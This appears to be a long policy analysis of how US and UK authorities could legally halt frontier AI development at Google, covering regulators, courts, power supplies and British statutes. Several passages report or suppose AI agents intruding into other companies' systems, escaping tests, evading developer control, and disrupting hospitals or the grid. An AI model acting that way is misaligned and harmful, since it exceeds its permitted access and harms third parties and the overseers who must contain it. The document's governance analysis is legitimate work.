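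The June order is weaker evidence than it first appears that existing law is enough. Anthropic chose to obey and negotiate, so the government never had to defend its reading of the law in a full trial. The order also only got a product withdrawn, which is the easiest part of frontier work to stop. Export law provides no obvious way to forbid an American engineer to train a model on an American chip when nothing leaves the country. The Defense Production Act might, but no president is known to have used it to stop work because the work was dangerous, and its allocation powers need regular renewal. A president who wanted to pause a Gemini run for two weeks could probably do so under existing law, especially if Google chose not to fight. To stop training for a year, he would depend on a court accepting an untested reading of the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950.

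On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would apply earlier in a model's development than Lieu's. It would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using one internally, and it would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. This would restrict work inside Google, where researchers use Gemini to develop the next Gemini.

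## US regulators, courts, states and the electricity supply

Congress has not passed Amodei's proposal or any other law that would let the government halt frontier AI work. A government that cannot declare an emergency would therefore have to use ordinary law: consumer protection, antitrust, state AI statutes, lawsuits, and control over the electricity and water that data centres need.

### The Federal Trade Commission

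The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law across the United States. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Officials indicated that other companies should expect similar demands (Asianet Newsable, *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*). None of these reports names Google as a recipient.

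The FTC's subpoenas, formally "civil investigative demands", can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company that objects can ask the commission to narrow the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and defying the judge's order is contempt. A demand to Google could produce the list of training sites that its technical reports leave out, but could not stop a training run.

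To stop conduct, the FTC needs an order under section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Unfairness and deception lead to different orders. Deception means misleading consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the usual order is to stop making the claim. If Google had falsely advertised its tests as sealed off from the internet, it could correct the advertisement and keep training.

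The FTC's authority over unfair practices covers the conduct itself. The agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The three companies whose systems Gemini entered in May could argue that they had no way to avoid a test they did not know about. But Google would cite the benefit to Gemini's hundreds of millions of users, and a judge would probably rather order Google to isolate and monitor the tests than to stop training. An order to isolate and monitor the tests might delay a run until Google had those safeguards in place.

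The commission's own hearings can take years, but it can ask a federal court to block a practice while its case proceeds, and a court can sometimes do so within days. Once an order is final, each violation can cost more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation.

The FTC has made companies delete models before. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A company can't cleanly remove what one dataset contributed to a model, because training mixes the influence of every example into the same weights. So if the FTC proved that Google had trained Gemini on unlawfully collected data, it could ask for the deletion of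 the whole model.

Being forced to delete a model would hurt Google far more than a fine, but Google could train a replacement on data it was entitled to use. The precedents are weaker than they look, because the companies settled and no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that fought back. The closest the FTC has come to ordering a halt was in 2023, when Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Google would fight much harder for Gemini than Rite Aid did for facial recognition, which a pharmacy doesn't need to sell medicines.

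Google is already under an FTC order. In 2011 it settled a case over its social network Buzz by agreeing to 20 years of outside privacy audits, and in 2012 it paid $22.5 million for violating the order. The order covers users' personal information and gives the FTC no authority over how Google trains or tests its models.

It is also doubtful that the commission wants to restrict AI. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, because it considered the order a burden on innovation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation.

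### The White House accord

Google signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, one day before the FTC's investigation became public. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulatory. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, none of which commits the companies to stop training.

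The accord is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing. Congress did not pass it, no agency can fine a company for ignoring it, and a signatory could leave without breaking any law. If Google's auditor recommended pausing a run, Google could continue anyway.

The FTC might be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because a company that publicly claims to have an outside auditor but has none may be deceiving its customers. Alphabet could also face claims from shareholders who relied on the statement. But Google could avoid both risks by announcing that it no longer followed the accord.

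### The search case

A federal court already supervises part of Google's business. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The remedy lasts six years, with a committee of technical experts to help enforce it. Google appealed in January 2026.

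The ban on exclusive contracts also covers the Gemini app, because Mehta saw chatbots as possible rivals to search engines and did not want Google to shut them out in the same way. So a judge can already bar Google from paying a phone maker to carry Gemini and no competing chatbot.

Judge Mehta has no comparable power over training, because an antitrust remedy has to repair the harm to competition that the court found. Google broke the law through its contracts, not by training models. If Google defied the judgment, Mehta could hold it in contempt and fine it until it complied, but the fines would be for signing forbidden contracts or withholding data. The Justice Department could ask him to change the remedy, but it would struggle to explain how halting Gemini, one of the strongest competitors in AI, would help competition.

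The case also shows how slow the courts can be. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and Mehta chose the remedies almost five years later. Google released every Gemini model up to 2.5 in that time.

### What the state AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important state law for Google because the company is headquartered there. Its strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year, a group that almost certainly includes Google. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally.

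They must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Gemini intrusions probably would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the main exception to the injury requirement is for a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, less than Alphabet plans to spend on AI every three minutes. No official can order a developer to pause. California came closer in 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

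The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires independent audits.

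California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer that lost it could have kept training.

| Measure | Main duty | Penalty | Can an official order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
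| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, incident reports and independent audits | Civil penalties | No |
| California SB 813, as introduced | None, because certification is optional | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection | No |

These laws may still help someone else stop the work, because anyone who sues a developer can use its breach of its own published framework as evidence.

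The federal government may also try to remove state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, and told the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws stand until a court or Congress overrides them.

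### Asking a judge to stop development

State attorneys general have turned to older laws that do allow injunctions. Florida has come closest to forcing a halt. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*). A federal judge sent the case back to Florida's state courts in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

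On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He cited the industry's own calls for regulation in support: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

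To get the injunction, Florida must show that it is likely to succeed at trial, that people face harm that money could not repair later, and that an injunction serves the public interest. Most of its lawsuit concerns what ChatGPT does to its users, especially children. A judge could accept those claims and still decline to forbid the development of new models, because an order about ChatGPT's behaviour would address the harm more directly. Three days before the motion, OpenAI also weakened the case for urgency by announcing that it had paused training its most capable models.

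A Florida judge can give orders to a company that does business in Florida, even about what it does elsewhere. But OpenAI would surely argue that one county court should not decide how a San Francisco company develops software for the whole country, and it could appeal at once. Florida would have to bring a case against Google before a judge could issue a similar order, which would face the same objection.

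Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that their demands include restricting its work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No laboratory can currently prove that, so a strict judge could turn the condition into a ban. Google data centres in three of the eight states, Nebraska, Iowa and Arizona, account for about 42% of the estimated power at its eleven American AI sites. If one of these three states sued Google and won, the court could seize Google's buildings and equipment there if the company disobeyed.

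California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His legal theory would suit a case against Google better than Florida's because it concerns how a laboratory tests models, including unreleased ones. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Google has confirmed three intrusions, which would make a much weaker case.

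Only one of these lawsuits names Google. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Google LLC, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of their most advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful or unfair business practice. The unlawful practices they allege include developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

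Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms from advanced AI, including harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". This is awkward for Google, but warning about a danger is not an admission of breaking the law. The complaint opens with incidents that mostly involve OpenAI and Anthropic.

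The groups face two hurdles that Bonta does not. First, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's courts let an organisation count money it had to divert to fight the practice, but Google would contest each group's figures. Second, California judges can decline to issue an injunction that would make them run a complicated industry, on the ground that this is a job for legislators and regulators. Deciding which Gemini models are too advanced to train, and checking whether Google had obeyed, would come very close to running one.

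If the plaintiffs won, an injunction could effectively stop Google from training new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the suit targets future models, so Google could keep selling its existing ones. Google would appeal, and the higher courts could suspend the order for a year or more while they considered the appeal.

### Who can cut the electricity

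Cutting the power would avoid any argument about what counts as a frontier model. But American electricity law exists mainly to keep power flowing, and the federal government and the states divide authority over the power supply.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. State governments regulate a utility's sale of electricity to a data centre, so the commission has no general power to disconnect one.

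Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department emergency power to order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a shortage. The department has mostly used this power to keep old power stations running. During a winter storm in January 2026, it allowed grid operators to call on backup generators at data centres, which relieved the grid without forcing the data centres to stop computing.

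Section 215A offers a more promising way to force a halt. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect the grid for 15 days at a time. These orders can bind the users of critical electrical equipment as well as its owners. A cyberattack can count as an emergency, so if Gemini agents were attacking the grid from a data centre in Ohio, the secretary might be able to have that site disconnected. The section would not help against a dangerous model that did not threaten the grid.

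When electricity supply runs short, grid operators can act within minutes by telling utilities to reduce demand, and the utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new users, including data centres, to accept disconnection in such an emergency. Operators can only do this during a shortage, though, and a data centre can usually run for a while on its own diesel generators.

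State utility commissions set the rules for how private utilities serve their customers. Under those rules, a utility can disconnect customers who don't pay or whose equipment is dangerous, but otherwise it generally has to serve everyone on equal terms. A utility that cut off Google because its AI model was dangerous would probably lose in court. Some governors have wider powers in a shortage. Ohio's governor can declare an energy emergency and restrict how much electricity businesses use, but he would have no grounds to do so if the grid were well supplied.

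Governments own some of the utilities. Publicly owned utilities supply all of Nebraska's retail electricity, and voters elect the board of the one that serves Omaha. The Grand River Dam Authority, a state agency, supplies Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma. The Nebraska and Pryor sites together have about 39% of the estimated power at Google's eleven AI sites. A hostile board could raise Google's rates or refuse to let it expand. But ending its existing supply would mean breaking a contract with one of the utility's largest customers, and the board would have to explain the lost income to the other customers who pay for the grid.

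Public authorities can refuse new connections much more easily than they can cut off existing ones. Texas paused grid approvals for new connections in August 2026, but this did not cut off data centres that were already running. In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped accepting new data centres around Columbus in 2023, and the state approved stricter terms for them in 2025. Google's existing campuses kept their power throughout. Measures like these limit the size of future training runs, so they may have a large effect over five years but almost none over five weeks.

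### Air and water permits

Data centres that draw their power from the grid need air permits mainly for their backup generators. If a state withdrew the permit, Google would have to keep the generators off, but the chips would run normally until the next power cut. A site that makes its own power with gas turbines is more vulnerable, because Google could not lawfully run the turbines without a valid permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency can also act against pollution that poses an imminent danger to health, but that authority does not cover dangers from an AI model itself.

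Water is a more direct constraint. Many of Google's data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, often from a city supply, and machines without enough cooling slow down or shut down to avoid damage. A city could restrict supplies during a drought, but like a utility, it would need a reason connected to water. Google could respond by running fewer chips or bringing in water from elsewhere. Withdrawing a permit also takes time, because the holder can normally demand a hearing and then appeal.

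### Why a cut at one site moves the work

Google's engineers can already delay computing work at one site or send it to another when the local grid is strained. Google reported that in 2024 it cut the power used by its machine-learning work during three periods of strain on Omaha's grid, at the utility's request. In 2025 it signed similar agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee. The reductions were short and Google had agreed to them, so they are weak evidence of how it would cope with losing a campus without warning.

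A state order would give Google more time to prepare than a power cut would. Google would learn of a proceeding at a utility commission or environmental agency weeks or months before it ended, so it would have time to move the training run before the order took effect.

Several states would have to act together to prevent this. If Ohio and Nebraska cut off every Google AI site within their borders on the same day, they would remove about 56% of the estimated power. The sites in Oklahoma, Iowa, Arizona, Nevada and Oregon would still have about 1,100 MW, enough to run roughly 70 pods of Ironwood chips if Google diverted all of that power from its other work.

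## UK powers already in law

Google has no campus of that size in the UK for ministers to disconnect. Ministers can reach the London staff (perhaps a fifth of the laboratory), two UK companies with almost no equipment, some buildings, and the money Google earns from British customers. Parliament has never given them a power to halt the development of an AI model. To stop frontier work, they would have to use a power written for takeovers, floods, wiretaps or dishonest companies.

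Since 2020, British users of Google's consumer services have had their contracts with Google LLC instead of an Irish subsidiary. This helps the minister because several British statutes apply to foreign companies that do business in the UK, and Google LLC could hardly deny that it does.

### Blocking a deal

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets a minister block, unwind or attach conditions to a deal that threatens national security, which the Act does not define. The minister can act only if someone has gained control of a "qualifying entity" or "qualifying asset", which section 5 calls a "trigger event", or is arranging to do so.

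Gaining control of a company usually means crossing 25%, 50% or 75% of its shares or votes. Assets include land, physical objects, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act's examples include source code, algorithms and software, so a model's weights very probably qualify. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before. Ideas, information and techniques, and any object outside the UK, are covered only if someone uses them for activities in the UK or to supply people there.

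When Google LLC trains Gemini on its own chips, the new weights are created on the machines of the company that will use them. Nobody has acquired them from anyone else, so there is no acquisition for a minister to review, however dangerous the model may be. The same is true of running the model or hiring another researcher.

It is less clear whether the government could stop Google buying the chips. Read literally, the Act could cover a pod that Google buys for a data centre in Ohio and uses to answer questions from people in Manchester. But the minister would have to show that the danger came from Google gaining control of those particular chips, when it already owns many others. In its published statement on the power, the government also says it expects to review asset purchases only rarely, although under section 1(8) the statement does not limit the power.

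Once there is a trigger event, the minister can start a review by issuing a "call-in notice". The review lasts 30 working days, and the minister can extend it by 45 more, for a total of about 15 weeks. The acquirer can agree to a further extension, and the review period pauses while the minister waits for information he has demanded. From the first day of the review, the minister can make an interim order under section 25 that requires or forbids particular actions, so that nobody can pre-empt the decision. A final order under section 26 can last indefinitely, but the minister must first consider the company's objections and be satisfied that the risk arises from the trigger event. Both kinds of order can govern what a company does abroad if it carries on business in the UK.

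Disobeying either order is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Officers of the company can be guilty too, and the Act's definition of a director includes anyone whose instructions the directors usually follow. That could cover a Google executive in California, whom British prosecutors would have to extradite.

The minister can instead impose a civil penalty of up to 5% of worldwide turnover, plus 0.1% for each day of disobedience. The Act counts the turnover of the offender and the businesses it controls, so the maximum depends on which company the order names. On its 2024 figures, DeepMind Technologies Limited would face at most £66 million, plus £1.3 million a day. Alphabet, with 2024 revenue of $350 billion, would face up to $17.5 billion, plus $350 million a day. That daily sum is more than 60% of what Alphabet plans to spend on AI each day in 2026, and over 17 times the fine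 in the US kill switch bill. But ministers could collect only from assets in Britain, because American courts do not normally enforce another country's penalties.

A company normally has 28 days to challenge an order in court, and the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it. LetterOne, an investment firm that ministers had ordered to sell a British broadband company, lost its case in November 2024, more than a year after it had made the sale.

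### Two possible triggers at Google DeepMind

The Act does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind because it applies only to events from 12 November 2020. The April 2023 merger with Google Brain is recent enough, but it probably was not a trigger event. The Act can apply to a reorganisation inside a group, but Alphabet rearranged managers and research teams, which does not transfer shares. Nothing in the UK company's accounts suggests that its shares moved because of the merger.

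A minister might argue that the merger gave Google LLC wider use of London's know-how, and so greater control of an asset. Google's lawyers would reply that the group was already paying for that research and could already use it. A minister can call in an event for up to five years, here until April 2028, but must act within six months of becoming aware of it. Google announced the merger publicly and newspapers covered it, so the six months almost certainly ended in 2023. The minister would therefore have to find a specific transfer of rights that the government had not known about, and any order could deal only with the risk from that transfer.

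A future transfer would be a better trigger. If Alphabet, expecting a British halt order, prepared to assign the UK company's remaining patents and unpublished methods to Google LLC, the minister could call in the transfer before it happened and forbid it the same day. Ministers have already used the Act to stop knowledge from leaving Britain. The first deal they blocked under it, in July 2022, would have let a Chinese company license image-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

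But the Chinese company had not yet received the technology, whereas Google LLC probably already has copies of whatever London has made for it. Freezing the legal title would not stop staff in California from using a method they already know. To have any effect, the order would have to forbid Google LLC to use the method anywhere in the world, and the Act's wording may be broad enough for that. The minister would also have to prove that the danger came from the transfer, and the method might be just as dangerous if it stayed in London. The order would not affect Gemini's code and weights if, as seems likely, another Alphabet company already holds them.

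The Act would give ministers more control if Alphabet sold the laboratory. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 areas in which a buyer must get approval first, according to HCR Law's *National Security Investment Act flowchart* (2024). The regulations define the area by use, including AI for cyber security and for identifying people or objects. A purchase without approval is void, according to *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2022). Ministers could therefore block a sale of the London company to a buyer they distrusted, but they could not use this power to make Alphabet stop the laboratory's work.

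### Emergency regulations

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* comes closest to granting a general power to forbid things. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of health services, energy, money or communications.

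AI agents shutting down hospitals would meet the definition of an emergency. A laboratory's plan to train a more capable model probably would not qualify, because section 21 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires that the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.

The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property, restricting movement and banning specified activities. They cannot ban strikes or set prison sentences longer than three months. The minister must be satisfied that the need is urgent, that existing law is inadequate, and that the regulations are proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights.

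Emergency regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can make new ones when they lapse, but a year-long ban would take 13 consecutive sets, each needing an emergency to justify it. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act.

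Suppose Gemini agents escaped from a test and began disrupting NHS hospitals, and Google refused to suspend the training run that had produced them. The obvious first regulation would close Google DeepMind's offices at King's Cross in London. Police could lock the doors that evening, but the researchers could continue their experiments from home the next morning, because these run on remote machines, mostly in the United States. They would lose in-person meetings and the equipment in the building.

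A second regulation could forbid anyone in the UK from using a remote computer to train, test or modify Google's most capable models. This would work much better because it would bind people directly, whichever Alphabet company employed them and whether they worked at home or in an office. Google's managers in London would have to suspend accounts or risk prosecution themselves. The minister could exempt the safety researchers who were helping to stop the agents.

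Police could not see which commands a researcher was sending over an encrypted connection, so they would need Google's access logs or an informant. Most staff would still obey the regulations, because a conviction could end their careers or lose them their visas. Researchers who flew to Zurich or Mountain View could resume work there. The regulations could also restrict travel, but ministers would struggle to defend a rule that stopped scientists from leaving the country.

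If emergency regulations banned London staff from working on a training run, engineers in California would take over their share of the monitoring and the run would continue. That would also make the ban easier to challenge in court. The Act treats emergency regulations as secondary legislation for human rights purposes, so a judge can strike them down. Google would ask how a ban on 1,200 people in London reduced the danger to hospitals while the same model kept training in Ohio. If the minister had no good answer, the ban would look disproportionate.

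A regulation aimed at Gemini's use in Britain would be easier to justify. Ministers could order Google to switch off any British machines running the model and tell internet providers to block access to it. This would give the hospitals some protection and cut off British customers, but it would not stop training.

### Notices to telecoms companies

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law, lets the home secretary give secret instructions to telecoms companies, a category that includes Google because it runs services such as Gmail. These instructions take the form of two kinds of notice, both set out in Part 9.

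A national security notice under section 252 can require an operator to take any steps the home secretary considers necessary for national security, including steps to deal with an emergency. A minister could try to argue that switching off a system is such a step, but the section's examples are about providing services, mostly to help the intelligence agencies. These notices go only to operators in the UK. The process is slow for an emergency power because the home secretary must first consult the company and get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge. If the company asks for a review, it does not have to comply until the review is over.

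A technical capability notice under section 253 can require a company abroad to do, or not do, things outside the UK. According to the *Explanatory Note* to the regulations, its purpose is only to ensure that the company can help with warrants for intercepting messages, hacking into equipment or collecting communications data. Google might have to keep Gemini conversations in a form that police with a warrant could read, but the notice would not affect the training of the next model. A notice lasts two years unless the home secretary renews it. British courts can enforce it against a company abroad only if it relates to interception or communications data.

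Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, a company that asks for a review must not reduce its ability to help with warrants during the review. An American company could therefore already be under a British legal duty to leave part of a worldwide system unchanged, though for surveillance rather than safety.

### What happened when London gave Apple an order

Apple's case is the best test of whether such orders work on a US company. Its Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even with a warrant. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice requiring it to keep the ability to read them. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* says the notice reportedly covered Apple users worldwide, and Computer Weekly reports that a later court filing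 described it the same way.

Within weeks of the first press reports, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and told existing users there that they would have to turn it off. By withdrawing the feature, Apple did in Britain what the notice apparently demanded, but it left its system unchanged elsewhere.

The American government objected strongly to the rest. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something one would hear about in China. Five members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, objecting to its hearing Apple's challenge in secret. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*.

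In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second one limited to British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's case because the circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new case in July 2026 (Henrys, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted*).

On 19 November three judges publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government had refused to admit this for almost two years. A spokesperson defended the notice, saying that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The judges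 have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. They are due to hear that question in the first half of 2027, about two years after Apple received the first notice.

The case suggests that a British order can change what a US company does in Britain within weeks, and that the US government will resist an order that reaches beyond Britain. Google could copy Apple's response by withdrawing Gemini from British users or moving work away from London, and contest everything else.

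The first Apple notice put Americans' private data at risk, which gave Gabbard unusually strong grounds to complain. Washington would have less to object to if Britain only told people in London to stop work, but an order to stop a training run in Ohio would interfere with American territory and industry far more than the Apple notice did. Britain also has more leverage over Google than it had over Apple, because a large part of Google's frontier research staff is in London. Threatening that research would hurt Britain too, since ministers want it to stay.

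### Export, data, competition and company law

Four ordinary powers remain, and each touches a different part of the work. The table puts them through the five questions.

| Power | What it can stop | Whom it binds | Fastest use | Penalty | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Act 2002) | Unlicensed transfers of listed technology | Mainly people and companies in the UK | About three weeks for a new listing | Up to 10 years in prison | Judicial review |
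| Data-protection notice (Data Protection Act 2018, section 149) | Use of personal data | UK companies, and foreign ones serving UK users | 24 hours if urgent | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or £17.5 million if higher | An appeal normally suspends the notice, unless it is urgent |
| Competition rules (Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024) | Unfair conduct in designated markets | Google and its group | Months, after consultation | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Competition Appeal Tribunal |
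| Public-interest winding-up (Insolvency Act 1986, section 124A) | The existence of one company | That company and its directors | Days, if a judge appoints a provisional liquidator | Contempt of court | A judge decides from the start |

Export controls would disrupt research in London most. If ministers listed frontier training methods and weights as controlled technology, a London engineer would need a licence to save new code on a server in Iowa or explain an idea to a colleague in California. Like the American order that would cut London off from Google's code, this would separate London engineers from the shared project. Ministers could act fairly quickly. The new controls they published in March 2024 on quantum computers and chip-making technology took effect about three weeks later.

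Britain has not listed general-purpose AI models as controlled exports, and a general licence lets exporters send most dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) to the United States without applying. Ministers would have to change both rules to block those transfers. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 also forbids them to restrict communication in the ordinary course of scientific research more than is necessary. A British export ban would cut off London's future contributions, but Google could keep using everything already in America.

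Data-protection law applies directly to training. Gemini's training data includes text about real people, and British law covers the use of personal data in connection with a company's UK operations even if the computers are abroad. If the London staff were involved in a training run in Ohio, the regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, could claim authority over the data used. It could tell Google to stop using the data of people in Britain, and Google would have trouble finding and removing every such record. But the order would not restrict dangerous abilities, so Google could lawfully train on a dataset without those records.

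The regulator has been cautious with DeepMind before. In 2017 it found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. It made the trust promise to change its practices but did not order anybody to stop using the app. Enforcement against American companies has also been slow. In 2022 the regulator told Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company, to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed and won in 2023, and a higher tribunal did not rule for the regulator until October 2025.

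Competition law mostly affects how Google distributes its AI. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google strategic market status in search and in mobile platforms, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct in those markets. The search designation covers the AI-written summaries above Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI features, which could remove some training material. The authority could not use these powers to prohibit a training run, because its rules must aim at fair dealing, open choice or transparency in the designated market.

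A minister can ask a court to close a company in the public interest, and in urgent cases a judge can put a provisional liquidator in charge within days. Ministers usually use this power against frauds, such as firms selling worthless investments. DeepMind Technologies Limited is solvent and nobody has accused it of deceiving anyone, so a judge might well refuse to close it.

If the judge agreed to close the company, very little would change. The liquidator would take control of a company with no staff and almost no equipment, and Google LLC could buy the researchers' work through another subsidiary. The liquidator would collect what the rest of the group owes the company, pay the creditors and give the surplus to the shareholder, another Alphabet company. On the 2024 figures, roughly half a billion pounds would move from the rest of the group to the company and back again.

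Closing Google UK Limited would do more harm, because it probably employs the researchers and a winding-up order normally ends employment contracts. It would also put thousands of people who don't work on Gemini out of a job. The minister would have to persuade a judge to close a large, solvent and lawful business because of what a sister company does in Ohio.

### What the AI Security Institute can do by agreement

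The AI Security Institute probably knows more about Gemini than any other part of the British government, but it has no legal power over the model. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and try to get around the safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix any problems before release.

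Google DeepMind gave the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before the model's launch in November 2025. The following month the two signed a memorandum of understanding on safety research, under which Google DeepMind shares proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two publish together. The research topics include monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which may reveal that the model is about to do something harmful. The memorandum is a statement of intent, so neither side could sue the other for abandoning it.

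The institute therefore depends on what Google decides to show it and when. According to press reports in August 2025, the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google released it to the public that March. About 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety promises it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They had no legal remedy because those promises were also voluntary.

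The AI Security Institute cannot demand a copy of the weights, a list of current training runs or a visit to a data centre, and it cannot delay a release. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. If the institute's staff found that an unreleased Gemini model could help to make a pathogen, they could tell Google and ministers. Google's managers would then decide what to do under the company's own safety policy.

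The institute's findings could still matter in court. A minister who wanted to make emergency regulations or call in a transfer of know-how would need evidence of danger, and the institute is the part of government most likely to have it. But Google gives the institute access voluntarily, and its lawyers might advise giving less if the results could support an order against the company.

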